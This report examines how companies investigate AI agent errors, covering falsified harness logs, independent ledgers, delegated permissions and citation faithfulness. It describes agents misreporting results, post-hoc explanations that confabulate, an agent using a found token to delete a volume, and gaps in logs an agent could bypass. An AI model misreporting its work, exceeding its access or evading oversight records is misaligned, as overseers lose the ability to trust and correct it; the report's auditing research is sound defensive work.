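| Volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The fault here is the bug that the agent was trying to fix, not a mistake by the agent. The records clearly helped models identify it, since no model named the bug in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code. They helped much less with judging whether the record itself was sound. Gemini flagged 85% of altered records, but it also flagged about two in five clean ones. If somebody had altered ten of a company's 1,000 records, Gemini would, at these rates, flag eight or nine of the ten along with more than 400 clean records. Claude would flag about five of the ten and about 50 clean ones.

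The researchers fixed the script that made the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown an original and its altered copy side by side, did not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. Clumsier changes would probably be easier to notice.

Missing entries are the hardest flaw to detect in a log. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models whether aider's records were faithful. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. When asked the same question about the 14 records with the invented sentence about passing tests, Claude rejected all of them and DeepSeek rejected 11. Yet when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. A company that uses a model to draft incident reports should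 therefore ask separately whether anything outside the agent's words supports each step.

A model's judgment of whether its evidence has support beyond the agent's own words also needs checking. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and label the ones that had such support. A fixed rule then traced who had written each passage. Claude labelled 87% of its passages as supported, but the rule found support for 69%. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Even the rule's figures were generous, because it counted tool results that the harness itself had filed. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude would again overrate its evidence by at least ten percentage points, and the gap was 30 points.

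### A second account, compared in both directions

As a remedy, *Hearsay* proposes an independent record of the same actions, written by a system that neither the agent nor its harness controls. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the researchers put a logging program at each of these two points. One copied every request to the model and every reply. The other logged which processes started, how they ended and which files changed. Together they wrote a ledger that the harness could not edit.

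Another program compares the ledger with the harness's record item by item. A ledger item missing from the record is an omission, while anything found only in the record is an invention or a rewrite. In the runs with the false sentence about tests, the ledger ended with the model's last reply, so the program found no counterpart for the sentence and reported it.

| Test | Falsified records reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
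|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 under the exemptions named in advance) |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The number of false alarms in the DeepSeek row depends on a list that exempts text a harness legitimately writes itself. The researchers extended that list after reading some of the records, which cut the number from 37 to 1. The GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses are better evidence because nobody could adjust the rules to fit them. The last row is a little weaker because the scoring script misread one harness's format, and without a later correction the count would be 47 of 56.

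The false alarms in the table come from the search for inventions and rewrites. The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all from SWE-agent, and each of those records was in fact missing tool calls.

A mechanical comparison matters as much as the ledger. When the researchers simply gave the model readers the ledger along with the record, the share of readers who named the bug changed by two points or less on the main runs. The researchers did not test whether having the ledger makes a reader better at spotting alterations.

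A false result is hardest to detect when it reaches both the model and the log. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues inserted code that could change a failing test result to a passing one before the model or the harness's record received it. The copy of the model's traffic then contained the same false result as the harness's record, so comparing the two would not have revealed it. But the operating system had logged the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where a failing result was altered, and it raised no alarms in 14 normal runs. The same problem could occur at a company without any deceit, for example if a faulty payment connector reported a successful transfer as failed. Every log downstream of the connector would repeat the error, and only the bank's record would show that the transfer had succeeded.

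### Why a log can prove an error but not the absence of others

Zhao gives a short proof that better seals on a log can't replace a second, independent record. An investigator might, for example, need to check that every external email the agent sent in March had a valid grant. The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it write their own log and may omit actions, while an independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it.

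In one possible version of March, the agent sends emails A and B, both with grants. In another, it also sends email C without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both versions. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent email C, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log or depositing its hashes with an outsider would not reveal email C, because it was never in the log.

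Two of Zhao's conditions for supporting such a claim follow from this. The coverage condition requires evidence that would expose any violating action missing from the agent's log, such as the log of a gateway that every external email must pass through. The completeness condition requires the company to test the log's completeness separately from its integrity, by checking it against a record that the agent and its team did not write. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If the agent can bypass the gateway, the gateway's log may also be missing violating actions.

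Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence, just as a log with missing fields can still prove a violation. One email known to come from the agent is enough if the log of grants is complete for the period and contains no grant that covers the email. But to close an incident, someone has to state that these customers were affected and no others, and an incomplete log can't support that.

Zhao's proof also assumes that the agent's team never logs an action that did not happen. The false test reports in *Hearsay* show how a harness could break that assumption. This is a good reason to compare the accounts in both directions, as Zhao recommends, looking for false entries as well as missing ones.

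### Which company records can serve as the second account

Few companies will soon build a ledger like the one in *Hearsay*, but most already have systems that record what agents do in them. To serve as a second account of an agent's actions, such a record must be protected from tampering by the agent, capture every action of the relevant kind, and include the details that determine each action's effect.

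A mail gateway does well on all three counts if the company blocks other routes for sending email. Its usual weakness is the shared account, which leaves the fourth email at Zhao's firm unexplained. The suggested fix is to have the gateway record which program connected to it. An investigator can use the authorization server's log in the same way for approvals.

Many databases log changed rows so they can recover from a crash or update a replica. When an agent edits customer records, this log should reveal changes that the agent's own log omits, but it generally won't show what the agent read. It is also no longer an independent check if the agent's credentials let the agent turn it off or delete it. At PocketOS, a change log stored on the deleted volume would have been lost with the data. Dai and colleagues did not test database logs, so their detection rates don't apply to them.

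Model providers may hold a third kind of record, their own copies of each request and reply. For the GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. On the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies for only about three quarters of the calls. A company that wants to rely on these copies should first find out which calls the provider stores and for how long. The copies show what the model received and wrote, but not whether a payment went through.

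The service that receives an agent's request can keep its own record of it, as Railway did with the deletion request. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes to make such records routine. Each service that an agent calls would sign a receipt for the request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond, and neither the agent nor the company running it could forge one. But the owner can't be sure of receiving every receipt, because if the log's operator returns only ten out of twenty, those ten still pass every check. The receipts also contain fingerprints of the request and the result instead of the text, so they are more useful for confirming a known request than for discovering an unknown one. According to Figuera, no services had adopted the scheme in 2026, so companies still have to ask suppliers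 for their ordinary logs.

The second account needs to be more independent when people outside the company have to believe it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that outsiders must still trust the company if the log is kept within its own systems. An engineer repairing a mistake can usually rely on the log from a gateway that another team runs, but a customer or insurer in a dispute has reason to want a copy from the provider or the receiving service.

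### Limits and costs

Two records can both miss an action that takes a route neither one covers. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one through their logging program. An agent on an employee's laptop, with a browser and a dozen logged-in accounts, has many other routes. If it uses one, the company's records show no activity, and Figuera concedes that an owner with no receipts can't tell an idle agent from one acting elsewhere.

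The ledger in *Hearsay* has a smaller gap at the end of each run. The harness never sends the last tool result back to the model, so the copy of the model's traffic doesn't include it, and the operating system's log has only the exit code. For an enterprise agent, that result may well confirm a payment or deletion that somebody later needs to check.

The evidence also comes from short programming tasks in a sandbox, under a single operator. Software tasks suit this method because the harness's record and the ledger contain the same text, so a program can match them word for word. Comparing "refund issued" in an agent's log with a line in a bank statement requires a shared identifier or judgement, and nobody in these studies measured how often such comparisons go wrong.

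The overhead looks modest. The logging program added about 1.2 milliseconds to a typical model call. The ledger needs slightly more space than the records it checks, though it took 2.8 times as much in the format the researchers used. The comparison needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code for each record format, and someone has to revise the rule when the harness changes that format. Privacy may be a bigger concern, because the ledger is a second full copy of every prompt, including any customer data in it.

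### The agent's own explanation

After an error, people tend to ask the agent why it acted as it did, and the answer can read like a confession, as it did at PocketOS. Dai and colleagues class an agent's own words as narration, and that label fits an explanation written after the event even better than a running commentary. The model that writes the explanation has the earlier conversation in its prompt, or whatever compaction has left of it. It is therefore reading the harness's record like any other reader, with the weaknesses that readers showed in the tests above.

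An agent cannot reliably tell what produced its action. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the internal processes behind their outputs, and that their explanations can be coherent but misleading, for instance because models tend to agree with the user. An angry question that already contains a theory of the failure invites such agreement. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) planted false beliefs in models and found that the models defended them with invented reasons. A model's stated reason can therefore differ from the cause known to the experimenter.

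An agent that is asked for its reasons will usually give some, whether or not it made a decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns against confusing a model's account of an answer it gave with its justification of an answer that the researchers assigned to it. If compaction removed a rule before the agent acted, an investigator who asks "why did you ignore the rule?" may likewise be asking the agent to justify a decision it didn't make.

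Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted text favouring a model's second-choice action into its reasoning. The model's preference switched to that action every time when its original preference was weak, and 62.5% of the time when it was strongest. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. So the written reasoning influences the choice, but less when the model already has a strong preference. Even so, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to the action. In one case in *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to start from a premise that denied human-caused climate change, and it reached practically the same answer as before.

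*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes the opposing view, arguing that models' explanations help people predict what the models will do. The explanations could therefore help investigators decide what to test before the agent runs again. But a good prediction about future behaviour doesn't establish what caused a particular deletion last Friday.

A responder can best use the agent's explanation as a list of leads to check against other evidence. If the agent writes that it never looked at the configuration file, the trace or the platform's log can confirm whether anything opened that file. If it writes that it assumed the volume belonged to staging, no log can confirm that it made that assumption. The responder can only rerun the task with the same prompt and files to see whether the agent repeats the mistake, then change the file to state plainly which volume is which and see whether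 the mistake stops.

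## What do permissions show about what an agent did?

Permissions can sometimes show which customers or files an agent did not touch, even when its log is incomplete. If a file server refuses every request outside one folder, the agent can't have used that server to change another folder. Within the permitted folder, though, permissions show only what the agent could have done, so an investigator still needs a record of the run to find out what it did.

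### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent may use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and is often shared by several agents and scripts. It may use an employee's login, as coding agents often do when they run on the employee's laptop. Or it may have its own identity, with permissions that an employee has delegated to it.

| Arrangement | Whom the receiving service's log can name | What remains unclear |
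|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account | Which agent or script acted, and for whom |
| Employee's login | The employee | Whether the employee or the agent acted |
| Separate identity with a delegated grant | The agent and the employee | Whether the employee wanted this particular action |

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's login, every later log shows the agent's actions as the person's own. Suppose an employee's account deleted 40 customer records, and the employee remembers deleting some of them on purpose. Restoring all 40 would undo legitimate work, and the log doesn't show which ones the agent deleted. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a static API key doesn't prove identity either, because anyone who has it can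 use it.

An agent can also use the wrong person's login. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tests an agent whose memory contains the logins of 99 simulated users, with a search that adds the best-matching entries to the agent's prompt. If the agent is working for one user and picks another's login, the service's log will show the name of someone who had nothing to do with the task. The agent usually has the owner's name when it saves a login, so its designers can store the two together.

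Actions taken through a shared account can still be traced to individual users if the platform records who is behind each session. In one AWS service, all users of a web application share a role (a set of permissions that a program temporarily takes on), but AWS labels each session with the user's identifier, and the agent's calls to other AWS services carry the same label. The label identifies the user only if the company has configured the role to allow it. AWS also marks calls that come through the tool servers it manages for agents, but a company that runs its own server has to add such marks itself.

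### From approval to log entry

OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, lets an agent act for someone without using that person's password. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend it for agents instead of a new protocol. An IETF working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' July draft and in September replaced it with AIMS, the draft standard whose minimum log fields omit an action's arguments. If Alvarez, the employee in Zhao's example, delegates access to the document agent, the flow has five steps:

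1. The agent sends Alvarez's browser to the authorization server with a request for certain access.
2. Alvarez signs in to the server and approves the request.
3. The server sends the agent a code by way of the browser.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the service checks the token before it acts.

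In a common format, the token lists the agent, the user, the service that should accept it, and what it allows. The service can therefore log both the agent and Alvarez. When an agent acts on its own behalf, as in a nightly clean-up, it uses its own credentials to get a token without Alvarez's involvement.

Amazon's cloud records an event in CloudTrail when a user authorizes access and another whenever its sign-in service issues or refreshes a token. These events identify the client program and the session. Later calls made with the token include the same session reference, so an investigator can trace the deletion of a server back to the authorization behind it.

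Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its identity service, is less clear. One page describes a field, agentType, that shows whether an audit entry involves an agent. But an FAQ says that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default and that investigators should look up each identifier separately. A company should therefore have its agent perform a harmless action and check what the log records. In a demonstration by the security firm Red Canary, the log entry for an email did contain the identifiers of both the agent and the user it acted for.

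NIST's own work on agent identity is at an earlier stage than AIMS. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project. NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify, authorize and audit agents, and how to make actions hard to deny later. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of those comments and invites more, so companies deploying agents now have advice from NIST but no finished guideline.

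### The reachable set

The reachable set is everything the agent's permissions allowed it to change. The affected set is everything the error changed, directly or through later steps. If services enforce the permissions, the reachable set includes every direct change, even any missing from the agent's log.

Suppose a support agent overwrites some customers' phone numbers, and an hour of its log is missing. If its token covered only the contact details of 400 customers and worked only from nine to eleven that morning, a responder can compare those 400 records with the previous night's backup and rule out direct changes to anyone else's. If the token covered every field for two million customers and never expired, the agent could have changed any of their records during the missing hour. PocketOS had this problem with a token that covered its whole Railway account.

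An agent can often reach much more than the permissions granted for its task suggest. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still find and use forgotten credentials. At PocketOS, the agent's task concerned staging, but it could open a file containing a far more powerful token. An investigator therefore has to list every credential the agent could read and what each one allowed it to do.

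Permissions also differ in what they restrict. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* gives the example of a network rule that lets an agent contact a payments service but doesn't restrict which payments it may make. To restrict the payments, the grant or the service has to limit the arguments, such as the recipient and the amount. Limiting each action still doesn't limit the total. An agent that may issue any number of refunds of up to $200 each can pay out $100,000 in 500 refunds.

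Permissions also don't limit an agent's effects once other systems react to its changes. An agent with permission to edit delivery addresses may have no access to the warehouse, but the warehouse will ship to any address the agent enters. Something similar can happen inside one cloud account. AWS lets companies apply stricter rules to actions that come through its managed agent server than to actions the same person takes directly. A company could use this to forbid agents from deleting stored files. But if the agent may still start a clean-up program that has its own permission to delete, the rule doesn't stop the program, because its request doesn't count as the agent's. An investigator who searched only what the agent had permission to change would miss the deleted files.

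### A click in a chat window and a grant

Zhao's external-email case shows how permission records and run records work together. The firm states that a person approves every external email. To make this claim checkable, Zhao limits it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, and tests them against version 3 of the firm's policy P-7. Under P-7, a person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the file before the agent sends the email. A grant the agent obtains for itself doesn't count.

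| Evidence | What it contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings | Permission to email any domain, and an approval step | Undecidable for March, since settings don't record emails |
| Email tx-19 | A grant that matches the agent's log and the mail gateway's | Complied |
| Email tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, but no grant in the server's complete log | Violated P-7 |
| Email tx-31 | No grant in the agent's entry, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
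| A fourth email | A gateway entry from a shared account, with no entry in the agent's log and no grant | Undecidable |

The settings are useful, but they can't show whether the claim is true. The agent could email anyone, even though its task involved one outside lawyer, so a responder can't rule out any address from the permissions alone.

The agent sent tx-23 to a press address on 6 March, after its chat interface had logged a confirmation under Alvarez's name. Because the agent's own interface wrote that record, a fault in the harness could have logged a click that never happened, or shown Alvarez one recipient and sent to another. Alvarez might approve a grant with the same click, but the authorization server, which the agent doesn't control, would record it. The grant also includes the file's hash, so an investigator can detect a later swap of the attachment by comparing that hash with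 the one the gateway computed.

Zhao extends the proof about missing log entries to approvals. If only the agent and its team recorded an approval, their records can't establish that a person gave it. The same holds if an independent record shows an approval but omits a value the policy requires, such as the recipient.

The violation by tx-23 contradicts the firm's claim about March. If the server's log had a gap, though, tx-23 would be undecidable, like tx-31. An auditor who reports "undecidable" should also name the missing record, so that the company knows what to keep next time.

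An action can violate policy without being a mistake that needs repair. Alvarez may have wanted tx-23 to go out, and could have approved tx-19 with the wrong recipient. A responder should therefore ask Alvarez about both emails, because a grant shows that someone approved an action but not that they understood it.

Kasselman and colleagues likewise say that chat confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". They want the agent to turn the confirmation into a request to the authorization server, which could, for example, send a prompt to the user's phone. They concede that the existing protocol for such prompts fits poorly when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task. IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an individual proposal from March, would have the server show the user a structured description of the operation and issue a token once the user confirms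 it. The token could include a fingerprint of the user's original prompt, so an auditor with a copy of the prompt could confirm what the user had asked for.

### When agents delegate to other agents

A coordinating agent may divide a task among several others, and each handover can make it unclear whose authority is in use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels: the person, the company running the agent, the coordinating agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. In a well-designed system, authority can shrink at each handover but never grow. If the coordinator passes on its own token, the sub-agent gets all of the coordinator's permissions, and the service's log names the wrong agent.

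An agent can also exceed its user's authority by accident. Suppose an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries asks an agent for a report, and the agent calls a reporting tool that can read the payroll database. The tool uses its own permission to read data the employee couldn't. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. An investigator who checked only the last step would find a valid permission and might conclude that nothing went wrong.

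To prevent this loss of information, *SARC* (2026), a framework for building controls into agent systems, requires every log entry to record who asked for the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, with which tool, and under whose authority and which constraints. The coordinator's log must contain this information for each worker, not just a summary of the result. A summary such as "the agent decided to issue the refund" would not show whether a person had asked for it.

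Within one company's systems, an agent or tool can exchange its access token for what Kasselman and colleagues call a transaction token. This token is tied to one transaction, so a token issued for a payment of a stated amount is not valid for a different amount. Its unique identifier helps an investigator match log entries from the internal services that handled the request.

Delegation between companies is harder. Under AIMS, the agent exchanges its token for a grant that the other company's authorization server will accept. But Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing mechanisms were designed for a single trust domain and a few handovers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, argue more broadly that when several organizations' agents share an environment, no organization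 can control all of it. A responder may therefore need a partner's help to read the logs and cut off access, so it is worth agreeing on that help in a contract before anything goes wrong.

Identifiers also have to stay unique over time. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic for platforms that host many agents, gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reuses. If the platform reused identifiers, a log entry from March could appear to describe an agent that the company created in June.

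### Permissions at the time of the error

Permissions often change because of the incident. If a responder restricts the agent's access on Monday evening, an investigator who reads the settings on Tuesday will calculate a reachable set that is too small, and may rule out customers whom the agent could have affected. A later rule can cause the opposite mistake. If the firm in Zhao's case adopted version 4 of P-7, which required two approvals, tx-19 would look like a violation even though it complied with version 3.

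The log therefore needs to record which version of the policy was in force at each action, and the company has to keep the old versions. AIMS's July text requires any machine-readable policies to be versioned and reviewable, but leaves their content to the company. *SARC* also records which constraints the system evaluated for each action, which could reveal a written rule that no program checked.

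A grant's version number isn't always enough to show what an agent could reach. A grant for "the files in this folder" may stay the same for a year while people add and remove files, so an investigator also needs the folder's history to work out which files the agent could reach at a given time. If a grant depends on who belongs to a group, the investigator needs the group's membership history too.

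### Revoking access

Revoking an agent's access is usually the first step in containing an error, because it can stop further damage before anyone knows the cause. Before revoking access, the responder should save a copy of the grant and the current settings, which takes little time. If the agent has its own identity, revocation affects only that agent. Revoking a shared service account could also stop payroll or the nightly backup, and the responder may hesitate while the agent continues to make changes.

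A revoked token may keep working because some services verify the authorization server's signature on the token themselves, and a valid signature doesn't show whether anyone has since revoked the token. If a token lasts an hour and the company revokes it after ten minutes, such a service could accept it for another fifty. Other services query the authorization server to check whether the token is still active, so they can detect the revocation at the next query.

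AIMS's July text relies on short-lived tokens and on notices between systems. A service may subscribe to notices of revoked sessions or increased risk. When it receives one, it must stop accepting the affected tokens and stop relying on stored decisions. Because subscribing is optional, a company needs to find out in advance which of its services subscribe and how long the others would keep accepting an affected token. IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft list of requirements, would also require permissions to end with the task, which would leave less to revoke.

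The responder can then check whether revocation worked. Microsoft gives every token issued from one login a common session identifier, so the responder can search the logs of email and other services for everything those tokens did. Any entry after revocation means a service was still accepting a token. The search won't find work the agent had already handed over, such as a scheduled payment, which someone has to cancel separately.

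Microsoft's logs can include an identifier for the template a company used to create an agent. Many agents can share a template, so if a fault in the template caused one agent's error, a responder can use the identifier to find the others before they make the same mistake.

### The case against very narrow permissions

Narrow permissions can make an agent less useful. Agents often need another file or tool in the middle of a task, and if the grant doesn't cover it, the agent must stop or ask someone. The NIST post warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. The authorization server would then have a complete record of approvals that nobody had considered. The post compares the problem to a known attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person gives in and accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but the post has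 no measurements of how quickly people become careless with agents.

Some restrictions also make an agent less useful without preventing much damage. Database tests by Kaya and colleagues showed that blocking commands that drop whole tables does little if the agent can still delete rows. Blocking row deletion too would make the agent useless for a job that includes deleting old records. Limiting it to certain customers' records would protect the rest and still let it do the job.

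Zhao addresses approval fatigue by letting one grant cover a batch. Under P-7, a person can approve several documents for one recipient at once, and an investigator can still check each delivery against the approved list. However, one careless approval can now send 40 files to the wrong person rather than just one file. The NIST post mentions a similar idea, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions in advance.

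Narrow permissions are hardest to justify when users must approve each new action. If a permission instead covers only certain customers, amounts and hours, users don't have to approve each action while the task stays within those limits, and responders have less to check. Companies can then require individual approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a confidential file to someone outside the firm.

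## Can citations show where a mistake came from and what else relied on it?

An agent can stay within its permissions and still make a costly mistake because a document it read was out of date. Suppose a wholesaler's sales agent answers customers by email and enters their orders. On 1 June the company replaces version 7 of its price list with version 8, which raises every price. A box of gloves, for example, goes from €40 to €46. Nobody removes version 7 from the agent's search index until 9 June, when a salesperson notices a quote at the old price. The log contains the quote, and the agent had permission to send it. To repair the damage, the company still has to trace the error to version 7 and find the other quotes and orders that relied on it. A citation may help with both, depending partly on how the system produced it.

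### How a system produces citations

Agents that answer questions from company documents often use retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds passages that match the question, the harness adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer.

In many systems the model also writes the citations. The harness numbers the passages and prompts the model to end each sentence with the number of its source. The model generates that number as it generates any other token, so the number can be wrong. If the model writes a web address instead, the address may not exist.

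Other systems use software to attach the citations. The search program can list the passages it returned, which rules out invented documents but includes passages the model may have ignored. Some model providers offer more precise citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Anthropic interface that returns the position of the cited text within the document.

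A system can also add or check citations after the model writes an answer, by having a second model compare each statement with the source text. The second model makes mistakes too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight AI judges on whether a source supported a claim. They scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. The differences between the judges could have been due to chance. The test was deliberately hard, with sources supporting only 18.4% of the claims.

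### Existence, support and reliance

A responder who finds a citation to version 7 on the €40 quote can check three separate things:

| Question | How to check | Result for the €40 quote |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in the document store | The store contains version 7 |
| Does it support the statement? | Compare the two texts | Version 7 lists gloves at €40 |
| Did the agent rely on it? | Change the source and run the step again | With €43 in the list, the agent quotes €43 |

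A citation identifies the cause of a mistake only if the agent relied on the cited source. Suppose the agent took the €40 from a note in its memory, then cited version 7 because the number matched. Version 7 would exist and support the statement, but if the company deleted it, the agent would still quote €40 from the note.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on the source to produce it. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which describes an agent for sustainable finance, adds that the document must be among those the system retrieved for the answer. This condition is useful because a responder can check it in the harness's log without having to interpret the text.

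### How often sources exist and support the claim

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including research agents, which search many pages and write a long report. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open. The researchers looked these up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to separate pages that had gone offline from pages that probably never existed. Between 3% and 13% of all cited addresses were dead and had no archived copy, though some of these may once have been real because the archive has gaps.

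Dead links were easy to reduce. When three of the models could call a link-checking tool before they finished, fewer than 1% of their final links were confirmed dead, compared with 4.9% to 16.0% without it. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. Checking is easier for a company citing its own files, since its document store can confirm whether a cited identifier exists.

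A bigger problem is that cited pages often don't support the claims. Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents and had an AI judge compare each claim with the page it cited. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The share of supported claims also fell as the agents searched more. With GPT-5.4, it dropped from 78.6% at a limit of two tool calls to 16.7% at 150, and with Claude Opus 4.6, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a reviewer who opened a few links and saw pages on the right topic would be wrongly reassured.

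The scores may be somewhat too harsh because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the agent may not have meant it to cover. The study also excluded agents that cite internal company documents, and newer models may do better. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how a particular company's agent would score, though they do justify measuring it.

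### Testing reliance by changing the source

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that an answer alone can't show whether a model relied on a document, because the model could have written the same text from its training. Its experiments alter components inside the model to see which affect citations. A company that uses a commercial model through an interface can't alter these components, but it can change what goes into the prompt and compare the answers.

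One way to test whether an answer relied on a document is to remove the document and run the question again. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a procedure that answers a question with all the retrieved documents, then repeats it without each one in turn, so ten documents require eleven runs. Each document gets a score that combines how much the answer's wording and citations change without it. The scores reveal sources the model cited but did not use, and sources it used but did not cite. In the paper's one worked example, a question about whether two film directors shared a nationality, one cited source had little influence while seven uncited ones changed the output. The count of seven should be read with caution, because the method sets its threshold so that about half the documents count as influential in any example.

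Removal can also miss a cause. If the search index holds two copies of version 7, removing one may change nothing.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed the documents instead. They gave a model a question with five passages and found a value, often a date, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They then replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had answered from its training if it repeated the original. They discarded cases where the answer contained both values or neither.

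Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from the model's training rather than the supplied passages. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers still carried a citation, about the same share as answers that came from the passages.

A program that checks whether passages support a claim did no better than guessing at telling whether an answer came from the model's training or from the cited document. In one model's 35 answers from training, the cited passage never contained the value in the answer, yet the program gave these claims a higher average support score than claims drawn from the document. A better checker should detect a wrong date, but in ordinary use the model's training and the document often agree, and then comparing the texts cannot show which one the model used. Removing passages separated the two kinds of answer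 only weakly, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The result depends on the replacement value. When dates were moved by two to five years, 8.5% of the largest model's answers came from training, compared with 17.6% when dates were moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of its records, that model reported the false value but also gave the true one and objected to the source. The test therefore measures how a model treats an altered document, which may differ from how it treated the original. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unedited, which roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from training. A responder testing the price list should use a plausible price, such as €43, and change it everywhere it appears.

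The responder also needs the original prompt and the same version of the model. Both the original and altered runs should be repeated several times, since a model's answers can vary. The responder has to disconnect the email and order tools first, or the test may send the customer another quote.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether matching words alone could lead a model to cite a passage. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added four words to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer and cited the episode.

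The citation moved in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. That slightly overstates the result, because the test measures how easily a citation moves, not whether the original one was wrong. The result is still worrying for companies, where successive versions of a document share most of their wording, so an agent that took a price from version 8 might cite version 7.

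### From an error back to the document

To trace the €40 quote backwards, a responder finds the run that produced it and searches that run's prompt for passages that contain the price. If the price came from another agent's summary, the responder repeats the search on the run that produced the summary. Each step ends with a candidate source, which the responder can test by changing it.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, automated much of this tracing for three open-source research systems, in which some agents search and take notes and another, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. Their method takes a sentence in the report that its citations don't support and compares it with everything the orchestrator received. If the sentence doesn't follow from that input, or the orchestrator lost a citation, the error began with the orchestrator. Otherwise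 the method repeats the check on whichever agent wrote the supporting passages, and continues back until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator and only 14.8% with the note-taking agent, even though the note-taking agent made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. A developer who fixed the least accurate agent first would have left most of the errors in the final reports.

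The method agreed with human reviewers on 76% of 50 sentences, so about a quarter of its verdicts need correcting. It traces passages that support a sentence, but as with any citation, this support doesn't prove that the agent relied on them. The method also needs a saved copy of what each agent received.

Links between inputs and outputs make it much easier to find where a mistake began. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and, using their full records, found the exact faulty step in 98.3% of them. When they removed the fields that connect each output to its inputs, the figure fell to 48.3%. They designed the records with these kinds of fault in mind, so real errors would probably be harder to find, but the drop is large enough to be convincing.

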